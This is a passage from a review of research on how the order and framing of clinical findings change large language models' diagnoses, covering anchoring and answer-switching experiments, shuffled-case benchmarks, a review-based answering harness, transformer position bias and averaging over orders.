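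Zeng and Zhang then replaced the previous estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Increasing the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3 8B's new estimate by 26.2 points on average. In a separate group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the same change raised the new estimate by 24.5 points.

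An ideal reasoner would use a previous estimate that summarised evidence it could no longer see. But here the current data covered the preceding 24 hours, which at these early assessments meant the whole stay in intensive care so far. An earlier estimate based on the same measurements should add little, and a model that gives it weight is partly counting the early evidence twice. The model could not know that the earlier estimates were invented, so it may have treated them as a sign of something missing from the data.

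Such double counting could produce primacy, because early findings lead to an estimate that then gives them extra influence over the next estimate. This resembles the way physicians read neutral findings as support for their leading diagnosis, but Zeng and Zhang measured only the model's estimates, not how it interpreted each finding.

The model still responded to new evidence after an earlier assessment. In another test, Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment fixed and made the new breathing measurements better or worse. A strong deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points, and an equally strong improvement lowered it by 25.6. Low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, which could explain some of the difference, so Zeng and Zhang also measured each change as a share of the remaining distance to 100% or 0%, much as the belief-adjustment model does. By this measure,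 the response to deterioration was still larger when the evidence was moderate or strong. A high estimate made early in a patient's stay may therefore be slow to come down as the patient recovers.

All the controlled tests used Qwen3 8B, which ranked patients by risk only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that performs this poorly may rely on any number it is given, and a better model might rely on such numbers less.

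Telling the model to judge the current data first moved its estimates slightly away from the previous ones, but no closer to the truth. Warning it that the previous assessment might be wrong also moved the estimates slightly away from the previous ones, and made the average error slightly larger. Zeng and Zhang also tried using the previous assessment only when it shifted the estimate in the same direction as clear changes in the patient's breathing. This filtered out many harmful shifts, but it kept the previous assessment's influence in only 5.6% of estimates, and the average error was still no smaller than when the model never saw the previous assessment. For this model and task, the simplest remedy is to have the model make each estimate without seeing the previous assessment.

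### When wrong diagnoses persist for other reasons

When a model's diagnosis stays wrong through several rounds of evidence, the model can seem to be relying on its earlier answer even if the cause is something else. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, in which the models had to request the information they wanted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the third round. This is much worse than GPT-5 mini's record in MINT, and Braitsch and colleagues call it anchoring.

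But the required answer also became more specific from round to round, so a model could correctly name acute myeloid leukaemia and still lose credit for leaving out the genetic subtype. This also made it hard for diagnoses to stay correct, and 156 of 307 correct first-round diagnoses (50.8%) were no longer fully correct by the third round. The models also requested only 26% of the available information in the third round, down from 57% in the first, so they often lacked the results they needed to correct or refine a diagnosis. Some models still did well, including Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its initial errors.

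Models can be slow to reach the right diagnosis even when they never see their earlier diagnoses. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 requested facts one at a time, and after each request a new, separate call to the model made a diagnosis from the facts so far. These diagnoses were right in 33.1% of 181 cases after three requests and in only 52.5% after 12. When the model instead received the facts it had picked as most useful after seeing the complete case, accuracy after 12 facts was 77.3%. Much of the difficulty was that the model had not requested the decisive facts, so even someone who read its findings with an open mind would often have missed the diagnosis.

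### Abandoning a correct diagnosis

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often abandon a correct early diagnosis, so they don't simply cling to their first answers. Guo and colleagues gave 17 models a complete medical question with two answer options, one of them correct. Whenever a model chose correctly, the next turn offered another wrong option and asked whether to keep the answer or switch. A single switch counted as a failure. They compared the results with the models' accuracy when shown all the options at once.

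On MedQA, average accuracy fell from 57.4% with all the options at once to 41.0% over several turns. The drop varied widely between models. Across three sets of questions, GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points, while GPT-4o lost 5.5 to 16.8 and Llama 3.1 70B lost 17.2 to 29.4.

Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for more than half of the average loss on MedQA. Without them, the average loss would be less than eight points. All three ended with about 6% of MedQA questions right, and about 13% on a set of published clinical cases. Flipping a coin at each turn would give almost the same results, 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three. This suggests these models were choosing nearly at random, perhaps because of the answer format, so their low scores are weak evidence that the suggestions persuaded them.

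GPT-5.2 was more likely to abandon a correct answer when that answer was "none of the above" rather than a diagnosis. In another version, where every other option was wrong, it kept "none of the above" through all the turns in only 49–70% of cases. It still distinguished good suggestions from bad ones fairly well. After first choosing "none of the above", it switched to a suggested option 89–93% of the time when the option was correct and 4–21% of the time when it was wrong.

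Guo and colleagues gave the models the complete case from the start and changed only the options in later turns. Their results might look like recency, but they don't show that models favor later findings. A model that switches its answer under these conditions may be treating the offer of an alternative as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

Fang and colleagues showed more directly that such hints matter. After the models had seen all the evidence and given a diagnosis, the next message presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. GPT-5 mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of cases after the clinicians' opinion and in 1.4% after the neighbours'. In a control that changed only the description of who gave the advice, its final accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. Deferring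 to clinicians led the model to abandon correct diagnoses it had reached from the full evidence, although some deference is reasonable because clinicians' opinions are usually worth more than neighbours'.

Later advice can lead a model to change its answer, but the model may be less likely to change if it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models gave an answer, received advice and then answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer, and 33.2% when they could not.

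Both effects make it harder to test how the order of findings in a conversation changes a model's diagnosis. If the model has already answered, or if a user's message hints at a diagnosis, the final diagnosis reflects that answer or hint as well as the findings. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for a diagnosis only at the end, as in MINT's question-last version, or by starting a new conversation for each diagnosis, as in *From Hindsight to Foresight*.

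## The same findings shuffled across a conversation

The experiment on laboratory results in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* moved only one kind of finding. Feng and colleagues shuffled most of the findings in each case, using MEDEVM, a benchmark of 1,050 published case reports that they introduced in September 2026. Depending on the model, 29.0–52.9% of the outcomes changed. Much of that change reflects when the models answered, and some of it would probably have occurred without any shuffling.

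### How MEDEVM works

The model receives one finding per turn and can answer only once, choosing from ten candidate diagnoses. It is instructed to answer as soon as the findings rule out the other nine.

Each case is labelled with the turn at which the findings are first enough to identify the correct diagnosis, called the sufficient point below. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) each looked for this turn, and the researchers kept a case only if all three chose the same one and a fourth model confirmed it. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% of them accurately labelled. Within a case, the reviewers' own choices of this turn had a standard deviation of 0.84 turns.

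The point at which the findings suffice for a diagnosis comes late, on average at turn 21 of 26. Requiring three models to agree on that point also favours cases in which one finding clearly establishes the diagnosis, and many ordinary patients never have such a finding.

Feng and colleagues created up to four new orders for each case. They shuffled only the findings before the sufficient point and left the decisive finding and everything after it in place, so a model that gets that far has received the same findings in every order. They first shuffled findings within each stage of a case (presentation, basic tests, advanced tests) and mixed the stages only if they needed more orders. With about 20 findings to rearrange, shuffling within stages should almost always have produced enough orders. Most of the new orders therefore probably kept the history ahead of the tests, which makes the experiment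 a fairly mild test of order.

### Why so many outcomes changed

Early answers inflate the 29.0–52.9% figure because the two diagnoses being compared may rest on different evidence. Qwen3 8B, the most extreme example, answered before the sufficient point in 99.1% of cases. Only 10.9% of its answers were right, about the same as choosing randomly among ten diagnoses, and two such random choices would disagree 90% of the time even if the order of the findings stayed the same.

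Shuffling also seems to have caused some of the early answers. In the original order, Qwen3.8 27B reached the sufficient point in 666 cases. It also reached that point under at least one shuffled order in only 420 of them, so in most of the other 246 it presumably answered early in every shuffled order. One possible reason is that shuffling sometimes moved a suggestive test result forward. The order affected the model's decision to stop, but we can infer little from this about how it would have weighed the full evidence.

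To separate the two, Feng and colleagues looked at pairs of runs that both reached the sufficient point. The table shows how often each model answered early or never answered when given the original order, then the results for these pairs. Divergence is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.693.

| Model | Answered early (%) | Never answered (%) | Cases with such pairs | Divergence | Different outcomes (%) |
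|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1 | 0.0 | 7 | 0.021 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6 | 1.1 | 76 | 0.016 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7 | 5.2 | 353 | 0.029 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6 | 8.9 | 420 | 0.009 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.0 | 9.9 | 545 | 0.013 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3 | 18.1 | 635 | 0.044 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 30.9 | 807 | 0.017 | 18.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 832 | 0.017 | 18.8 |
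| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6 | 37.4 | 780 | 0.015 | 20.6 |

Excluding Qwen3 8B, which had only seven usable cases, the models gave conflicting answers in 6.2–20.6% of these comparisons, although their probabilities at the sufficient point were very similar on average.

Switches from one confident diagnosis to another can explain only a small part of this. If a model gave one diagnosis a 90% probability under one order and a different diagnosis 90% under the other, the divergence would be at least 0.37. Kimi K2.6's average divergence was 0.017, so at most about 4.5% of its comparisons could have been switches of this kind, yet 18.3% ended with a different diagnosis.

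Some of the other differences may come from near-ties, where a tiny shift changes the leading diagnosis. But a model also has to decide whether to answer or wait for more findings. Suppose it assigns the correct diagnosis a probability of 85% under both orders, but is 51% likely to answer under one and 49% likely under the other. If it always takes the more probable action, it answers in one run and waits in the other. If it then keeps waiting until the findings run out, the outcomes differ even though the model favoured the same diagnosis throughout.

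The table suggests that this happened often. The share of different outcomes and the share of cases the model never answered both rise from the top row to the bottom, but divergence doesn't follow that order. Many of the disagreements are therefore probably between a diagnosis and no diagnosis, which for a patient is quite different from receiving two conflicting diagnoses.

These lower figures also leave out every comparison in which either order led to an early answer, and order may have mattered most in those cases. The remaining comparisons differ for each model, so the 6.2% for Qwen3 14B and the 20.6% for DeepSeek do not show that Qwen3 14B is less sensitive to order.

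### How unstable the models are anyway

The best baseline would be to run the same order twice, but Feng and colleagues don't report doing this. Their closest test added text with no new information at several points in a case, either by repeating an earlier finding or by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about sunny weather. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons, and Qwen3 8B was the least stable.

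These models evidently change their responses for trivial reasons. However, the percentages can't simply be subtracted from the disagreement between orders, because they cover only one response and a model has about 20 chances to diverge over a whole case.

A later experiment in the same paper allows a better comparison because it measured how such insertions affected whole runs. It included Claude Opus 4.8 and four of the original models. The table shows the percentage of outcomes that changed.

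| Model | Findings shuffled | Irrelevant text added | Finding repeated | Finding paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.4 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.1 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.7 | 29.0 |

For DeepSeek, shuffling the findings changed only slightly more outcomes than repeating one of them did. For Qwen3.8 27B, it changed about four times as many as any of the insertions, which is consistent with the signs that shuffling made this model answer early. The other three models fell between these two. The order itself may not be why shuffling changed more outcomes than the insertions did, since moving 20 findings is a much larger edit than adding a sentence.

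The two experiments' results also differ for the original order. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the first and 49.6% in the second, although it worked alone both times. Some other difference, perhaps a setting or the selection of cases, must have had a large effect on when the model answered.

Other studies give a rough idea of what reruns might have shown. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions, some from medical exams, ten times each. Models with two to eight billion parameters typically answered only 50–80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperatures, while medium-sized models seemed much more consistent. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with identical settings on clinical prediction tasks. Pairs of runs scored differently on about 8–20% of the questions,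 although the average score varied by no more than one point.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the earlier medical studies of repeatability they reviewed all scored single responses. Those studies therefore can't supply the missing baseline for a 26-turn conversation.

### Misleading findings

In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues also inserted findings that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. One patient was a 56-year-old man whose hearing had worsened for a year because of a ball of fungus in his middle ear. They inserted a test result suggesting fluid behind the eardrum. The next finding, a tissue sample containing fungus, settled the diagnosis.

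Each misleading finding had a weak and a strong version. When it came early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11–25 percentage points more than the weak one. After all the evidence had arrived, the probability was still 4–13 points higher with the strong version. Stronger evidence for a diagnosis should have some effect on the final probability, but very little once another finding has clearly ruled that diagnosis out.

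The misleading finding had a slightly larger immediate effect when it came later. The median across models was 20 points when it came early, 24 just before the decisive finding and 26 just after it. The models had received different evidence by each stage, so this difference isn't strictly an order effect, though it resembles recency. A proper test would compare the final probabilities after early and late insertion, when the full set of findings is the same. The published summary doesn't allow this comparison, because it gives the final probability of the wrong diagnosis for early insertion, but only how often the correct diagnosis ranked first for late insertion.

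### Written reasoning led to earlier answers

All the results on shuffling come from models with written reasoning turned off. When Feng and colleagues turned it on for seven of the models, the share of cases answered early rose to 94.1–99.7%, and six of the seven became less accurate. DeepSeek's early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3% of cases, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The 70.5% excludes the 37.4% of cases that DeepSeek left unanswered without reasoning. If those count as wrong, its accuracy fell from about 44% to 28%.

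The models also looked extremely confident. Qwen3 14B gave its leading diagnosis a probability that averaged 99.8 percentage points higher than the runner-up's, though only 12.0% of its answers were right. But the researchers measured these probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. By then it had usually settled on an answer, so the probabilities are a poor measure of how uncertain it was beforehand.

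The instructions may have encouraged the models to rush, because they describe the task as choosing from a closed list and not a real clinical workup. The results therefore don't show that reasoning generally harms diagnosis. With reasoning on, only 3–51 cases per model reached the sufficient point, far too few to show whether reasoning makes a model weigh the same findings more consistently when their order changes.

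### Controlling when the model answers

In another experiment, whenever the model answered before the sufficient point, Feng and colleagues blocked the answer, hid it from the model and sent the next finding. Among the cases that had originally ended early, 32.9–50.5% went from wrong to right and only 1.9–6.2% from right to wrong. The researchers used this block only with the original orders. Using it with shuffled findings would have been a good test of order, because every run would have reached the same evidence. The block also requires knowing the sufficient point in advance, which nobody does with a real patient.

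Their proposed system, EVD-Harness, is designed to use the findings themselves to decide whether the model should answer. At each turn, it searches a reference collection built from other case reports and retrieves pages on how to distinguish similar diseases. The model then proposes a diagnosis or waits. If it proposes one, a separate call to the same model reviews the proposal, explains which findings favour it over its rivals and looks for missing information that could change the choice. The reviewer must quote the patient's record, and a program checks that each quotation matches it exactly. The system submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it and the quotations pass. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

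With this system, shuffling changed 0.9–4.5% of outcomes, compared with 28.5–44.5% when the same five models worked alone. This is probably because the system answered exactly at the sufficient point in 66–74% of cases, up from 25–42%. The decisive finding never moved, so two runs that both answer at that point have the same evidence. Even so, the 0.9% for Kimi K2.6 is remarkably low, because it was wrong or gave no answer in 22% of cases and must have failed in almost exactly the same way whatever the order.

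Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, from 34.2% to 85.3%, but working alone it had never answered 59.8% of the cases. A breakdown on 200 cases shows that much simpler changes account for most of its improvement:

| Version | Claude's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.5 |
| Sees only its last two actions | 46.5 |
| Also uses the system's response format and processing | 75.0 |
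| Full system, with reference pages and reviewer | 86.5 |

For the other four models, the response format and shorter history together slightly lowered accuracy, so their gains came from the reference pages and the reviewer. Still, the shorter history alone cut the share of cases DeepSeek never answered from 39.5% to 1.0%, apparently because a long record of its own decisions to wait had made it more likely to wait again.

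The system helped much less when models received a whole case at once. On one set of whole-case questions, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +4.1 points. This also suggests that its main benefit is in deciding when to answer.

### The hindsight–foresight experiment

*From Hindsight to Foresight*, published in October 2026, tested the order of facts in 100 cases. For each case, a model first read all the facts, without being told the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. The model then diagnosed the patient from the first fact, the first two, and so on up to six. Each diagnosis used a separate call, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. The paper's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model, but its detailed methods list DeepSeek V3.2 for this test.

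If $a_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ facts, the score is

$$\text{score}=\tfrac16\,(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5+a_6)$$

Putting the most useful facts last instead of first lowered the score from 70.3% to 44.3%, but even an ideal reasoner would show a gap. Suppose one of the six facts settles the diagnosis and the other five are useless. An ideal reasoner would score 100% if that fact came first, because it would be right after every fact, but only 17% if it came last, even though its final diagnosis would be the same.

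A similar case from the paper itself involved a 44-year-old woman with a longstanding lump on her shin, a harmless growth called a dermatofibroma. The most useful fact was that the lump dimpled when pressed. With the useful facts first, the model gave the correct diagnosis at all six steps. With the order reversed, it was correct only from the fourth step on, which halved its score even though its final diagnosis was still correct.

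Accuracy after all six facts would be a cleaner test, because both orders then contain the same evidence. The paper does not report it for the reversed order. For the original order, the nearest figure is 75.7%, from a larger group of 181 cases that includes these 100. Average accuracy over the six steps in that group was 70.1%, almost the same as in the 100 cases, so 75.7% is probably a good estimate for them too.

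If accuracy in the reversed order also ended at 75.7%, it would have to average 38% over the first five steps to give a score of 44.3%. That is quite plausible for steps that lack the most useful facts, so the whole 26-point gap could exist without any order effect. But if accuracy ended at only 60%, which would be a serious order effect, the first five steps would have to average 41%, so the score is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases.

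The test that re-ranked facts the model had requested itself is a little more informative. Many of those sets had fewer than six facts, and the diagnosis from the full set filled the remaining places in the score. Because the sets averaged about 3.5 facts, that diagnosis filled more than half of the places. The 9.3-point gain from re-ranking therefore probably includes some changes in the final diagnosis. In the dermatofibroma case, the same three facts led to a wrong diagnosis in the original order and the right one after re-ranking. However, that diagnosis counted four times in the score, so one lucky response would have had a large effect.

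In another part of the study, 10.6% of diagnoses changed between right and wrong by chance when the researchers repeated them from the same evidence, even at a temperature of zero.

Only one of the paper's comparisons of order has a proper baseline, and it concerns the ranking of facts, not the diagnosis. When the researchers reran the ranking on an unchanged list, the model chose the same most useful fact as before in 79–80% of cases. When they shuffled the list, it did so in 77%. Shuffling therefore made almost no difference beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

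*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which the same piece of scientific evidence came first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral items, whose order never changed. The comparison used the probabilities that the models stated after all ten items. In four of the model versions tested, including both modes of Qwen3, the evidence moved the final probability further when it came first. Neither early stopping nor a change in the evidence can explain this primacy effect.

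## Why position in the prompt changes a model's answer

A language model performs different calculations on the same findings when their order changes, so the order can change its diagnosis. This does not show which order will produce the better diagnosis, and medical experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early or late text has more influence.

### How order enters the calculation

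Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. Models that write text from left to right normally have a causal mask, which keeps information from later tokens out of each token's list.

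Suppose a prompt contains the physical examination, then the laboratory results, then the question. The model can use the examination when it encodes the laboratory results, so it encodes a raised white cell count as a raised count in a patient with a tender abdomen. But it encodes the tender abdomen without reference to the blood test, which comes later in the prompt. If the laboratory results come first, the reverse is true. In either order, the model can use both blocks when it encodes the question, but its encodings of those blocks differ between the two orders.

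A toy calculation shows how this can favour the first block. In it, E, L and Q are single tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, Q is one third E, one third L and one third Q. In the second layer, Q draws on an L that is already half E, so E's share of Q grows. The table shows what Q consists of at each stage.

| | E | L | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
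| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After two layers, if each token keeps half of its old contents each time | 32% | 24% | 44% |

After two layers, E has more than twice the share of L only because it came first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, in a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

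Real models don't go that far, largely because residual connections carry each token's old contents forward and add the new information to them. The last row of the table imitates this. E's advantage over L shrinks, and the first and last tokens both have a larger share than the middle one, so the shares form a U when plotted against position.

Position also enters more directly. Most models have a position encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are and usually favours nearby ones. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. By Wu and colleagues' approximation, the tokens with the most influence after t layers lie about

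$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

tokens back. With 32 layers, that is about 304 tokens back if m is 0.1 and 49 if m is 0.5. A stronger penalty therefore favours recent text, while more layers favour earlier text. Another common encoding, RoPE, has a similar but weaker effect.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combined the causal mask, residual connections and position encoding in one theory and tested it on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The paper measured a token's influence by how much a tiny change to it altered the probability of the predicted next word. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the theory's predictions differed from the measured patterns by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. The measured patterns were often U-shaped, with more influence near the start and end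 of the prompt than in the middle.

This is good evidence that the start and end of a prompt tend to have more influence than the middle. But the result is an average over ordinary web and encyclopaedia text, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether it explains errors on actual tasks. A model can also give the same answer from different internal states, and in most of the experiments that changed the order, most answers stayed the same.

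It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a U-shape for untrained networks without position encoding. But Wu and colleagues, who trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, found a U-shape in accuracy only when the training examples had the answer at the beginning or end. The two results are compatible because the first concerns influence in untrained networks and the second concerns accuracy in trained ones. The advantage Chowdhury derived for late positions applies only to the last token, which in a clinical prompt usually belongs to the question or instructions, so it would not by itself help the last block of findings.

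Models may also have learned the usual order from clinical notes and so handle it better than other orders. Guan and colleagues suggest something similar for ordinary text, where shuffling may disrupt patterns that a model has learned to process in one sequence. For clinical notes this is a conjecture, and the little evidence available is against it. In Hager and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 Chat and WizardLM did slightly worse on average with the usual order than with any other.

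### Position effects in medical tasks

The best-known study of position is *Lost in the Middle*, which Nelson Liu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave models a question and several documents, and the models found the answer less reliably when it was in a document near the middle. The same year, Chen and colleagues reported that the order of premises in a reasoning problem also affects models' answers. Such problems are closer to diagnosis, which requires combining facts as well as finding them.

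Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in health records. Basu analyzed 2,196 answers to clinicians' questions, 366 from each of six older models, including versions of GPT-4, and located each correct answer in the patient's record. The models were most accurate (59.5%) when the correct answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record and least accurate (37.6%) when it lay 70–80% of the way through.

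Basu describes this as a U-shaped curve, but accuracy does not peak at the start or reach its lowest point in the middle. When the answer was in the middle 40% of the record, accuracy was 43.2%, only two points below the 45.2% for the rest.

The 21.9-point gap may be due to chance. The published confidence intervals imply that the estimate for each tenth of the record has a standard error of about seven points. If position made no difference and the ten estimates varied independently, the best and worst would still differ by about 21 points on average.

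Basu also did not test the same information in different positions. Different questions had their answers in different places, and questions about recent events may be harder or easier than questions about old ones regardless of position. The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, but even the GPT-4 versions could take only about 32,000 at once, so some answers may have been missing from the prompt.

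*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a much better controlled test. It added one misleading but irrelevant sentence to each of 1,273 exam questions, most of which describe a patient. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, which led a model to choose "teardrop cells" instead of the correct "smudge cells". Some of the added sentences attribute a medical detail to another person, and others use a medical term as a joke or metaphor. The researchers put the same sentence at the start of the case, in the middle, or at the end, just before the question.

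All nine models were least accurate when the sentence came at the end, scoring 4.1–10.5 points lower than with the other two positions. The table shows accuracy (%) for seven of them, averaged over the two kinds of sentence.

| Model | No added sentence | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 52 | 34 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63 | 44 | 42 | 34 |
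| Phi-4 14B | 71 | 57 | 57 | 51 |
| MedGemma 27B | 73 | 58 | 59 | 52 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 75 | 64 | 62 | 55 |
| Qwen3 8B with written reasoning | 78 | 66 | 63 | 57 |

This is a recency effect, and it comes from order because only the position of one sentence changed. It doesn't fit the U-shape, in which a misleading sentence should do least harm in the middle. For most of these models, the sentence did about as much harm there as at the start. The effect also goes against the primacy that the causal mask produces. A sentence at the start can affect how the model encodes the whole case, while one at the end can affect only the question and answer options. In these short cases of about 120 words, being close to the question evidently mattered more.

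The way Hong and colleagues chose the sentences may exaggerate the effect. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote up to eight candidates for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that model hardest towards a wrong answer. If they tested the candidates at the end of the case, where the benchmark normally places them, the selection would favour sentences that mislead most in that position.

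Their other experiments show that the added sentence does lower accuracy through attention. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, the average accuracy of four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, almost the same as without the sentence. Models could still be misled when they wrote out their reasoning. In the parrot case, Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

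*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) contradicts itself on whether the beginning or the end of a text matters more to the medical model MedGemma. The four-billion-parameter version answered yes/no/maybe questions about 1,000 research abstracts. Its accuracy was 45.8% with the whole abstract, 44.5% with one half and 13.8% with the other. The paper's abstract and discussion attribute the drop to 13.8% to removing the beginning, which would mean the beginning matters more. But its methods section and results table give 13.8% as the accuracy with the first half and 44.5% as the accuracy with the last half.

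The table's version is more plausible, because the model scored 41.9% with only the concluding sentences and 28.9% with only the background. Research abstracts usually put their findings near the end, so cutting the end removes the answer. In any case, deleting half a text changes the information as well as its position, so the result is little evidence of primacy or recency.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* provides clearer evidence of primacy. Clinical models choosing between a real guideline and a fake one picked the first one shown roughly three quarters of the time. They chose correctly in 82.3% of trials when the real guideline came first and 36.7% when the fake one did. The first guideline was also labeled "Tool A", so some of the preference may have been for the letter A. Feng and colleagues found that reassigning answer letters alone can change outcomes.

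In another clinical task, order made almost no difference. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) had a model compare pairs of patients to rank their risk of dying in intensive care. Always putting the reference patient first, instead of shuffling the pair, changed the ranking score by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual comparisons could still have changed and cancelled each other out in the overall score.

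The same model can show primacy or recency depending on the form of the question. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, described imaginary job candidates with three positive and three negative adjectives. When GPT-4o saw two candidates together, identical except for the order of the adjectives, it chose the one with the positive adjectives first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. When it rated the candidates separately, it usually gave both the same score, but it rated the one with the positive adjectives last higher in 23% of pairs and the other higher in 9.5%.

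*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on judging many items together. More than half of the models did worst when most of the important items were in the middle, but no arrangement was worst for every model.

These experiments give no general rule about where to put a decisive finding. They also mostly test tasks other than diagnosis, such as finding a fact in a record, choosing a guideline or ranking patients by risk. The exam questions come closest to testing diagnosis, but only some ask for one, and the sentence whose position varied was irrelevant to the patient. The best evidence on diagnosis still comes from the rearranged hospital records and shuffled case reports, which also show no consistent direction of effect.

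### Order sensitivity in recent models

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, using six orders for each question. In one part of the study, they shuffled short passages of evidence in three sets of questions, one of them medical. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer at least once across the six orders on 13% of questions, ChatGPT 5.5 on 23%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 24%, and the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on 72%. The leading models all had reasoning turned on, so reasoning did not remove the effect of order.

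Answers are more likely to differ across six runs than across two, so these figures aren't comparable with Feng and colleagues' disagreement rates. Some of the changes were due to chance. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this by repeating a single order six times. The two Gemini models changed their answers substantially more often across orders than across repeats, including on the medical questions. The researchers didn't run this control on Claude or ChatGPT, whose reasoning interfaces don't accept a temperature of zero.

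More capable models were much less sensitive to order, but order affected every model. Changing the prompt's instructions helped Gemini with some kinds of questions but not others. Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Averaging over orders

A more reliable remedy is to run the model on every order and average the probabilities it gives each diagnosis. For n blocks of information,

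$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}p(y\mid x_\pi)$$

where y is a diagnosis, π runs over all the permutations, and x_π is the case in that order. However the blocks arrive, the complete set of orders is the same, so the average must be the same too, apart from any chance variation between runs. As in any test of order, the text of each block must state when things happened.

Averaging over every order takes 6 runs for three blocks, 24 for four, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. It is therefore practical for the main parts of a case, but not for 20 separate findings.

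With more blocks, one can average over a random sample of orders, but the result depends slightly on which orders are sampled. If the model's probability for a disease varies between orders with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 5.3 points over eight random orders and 1.5 points over 100. Two samples could still favour different diagnoses in a close case.

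Rotating the list, by moving the first block to the end each time, takes fewer runs. Five blocks need only five runs, and each block appears once in every position. The result does not depend on where in the cycle the list starts, but it can still depend on which block follows which.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can take a majority vote of its answers under the different orders, though this may give a different result from averaging the probabilities. Suppose only pancreatitis and cholecystitis are possible, and the model gives pancreatitis a probability of 55% in four orders and 10% in the other two. Pancreatitis wins the vote four to two, but its average probability is 40%, so averaging favours cholecystitis.

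The same example shows that averaging does not guarantee accuracy. If the patient has pancreatitis, a randomly chosen order gives the right diagnosis two times in three, while averaging always gives the wrong one. If the model is wrong in every order, neither method can help.

Averaging does guarantee something weaker. For the true diagnosis y*,

$$-\log \bar p(y^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}-\log p(y^*\mid x_\pi)$$

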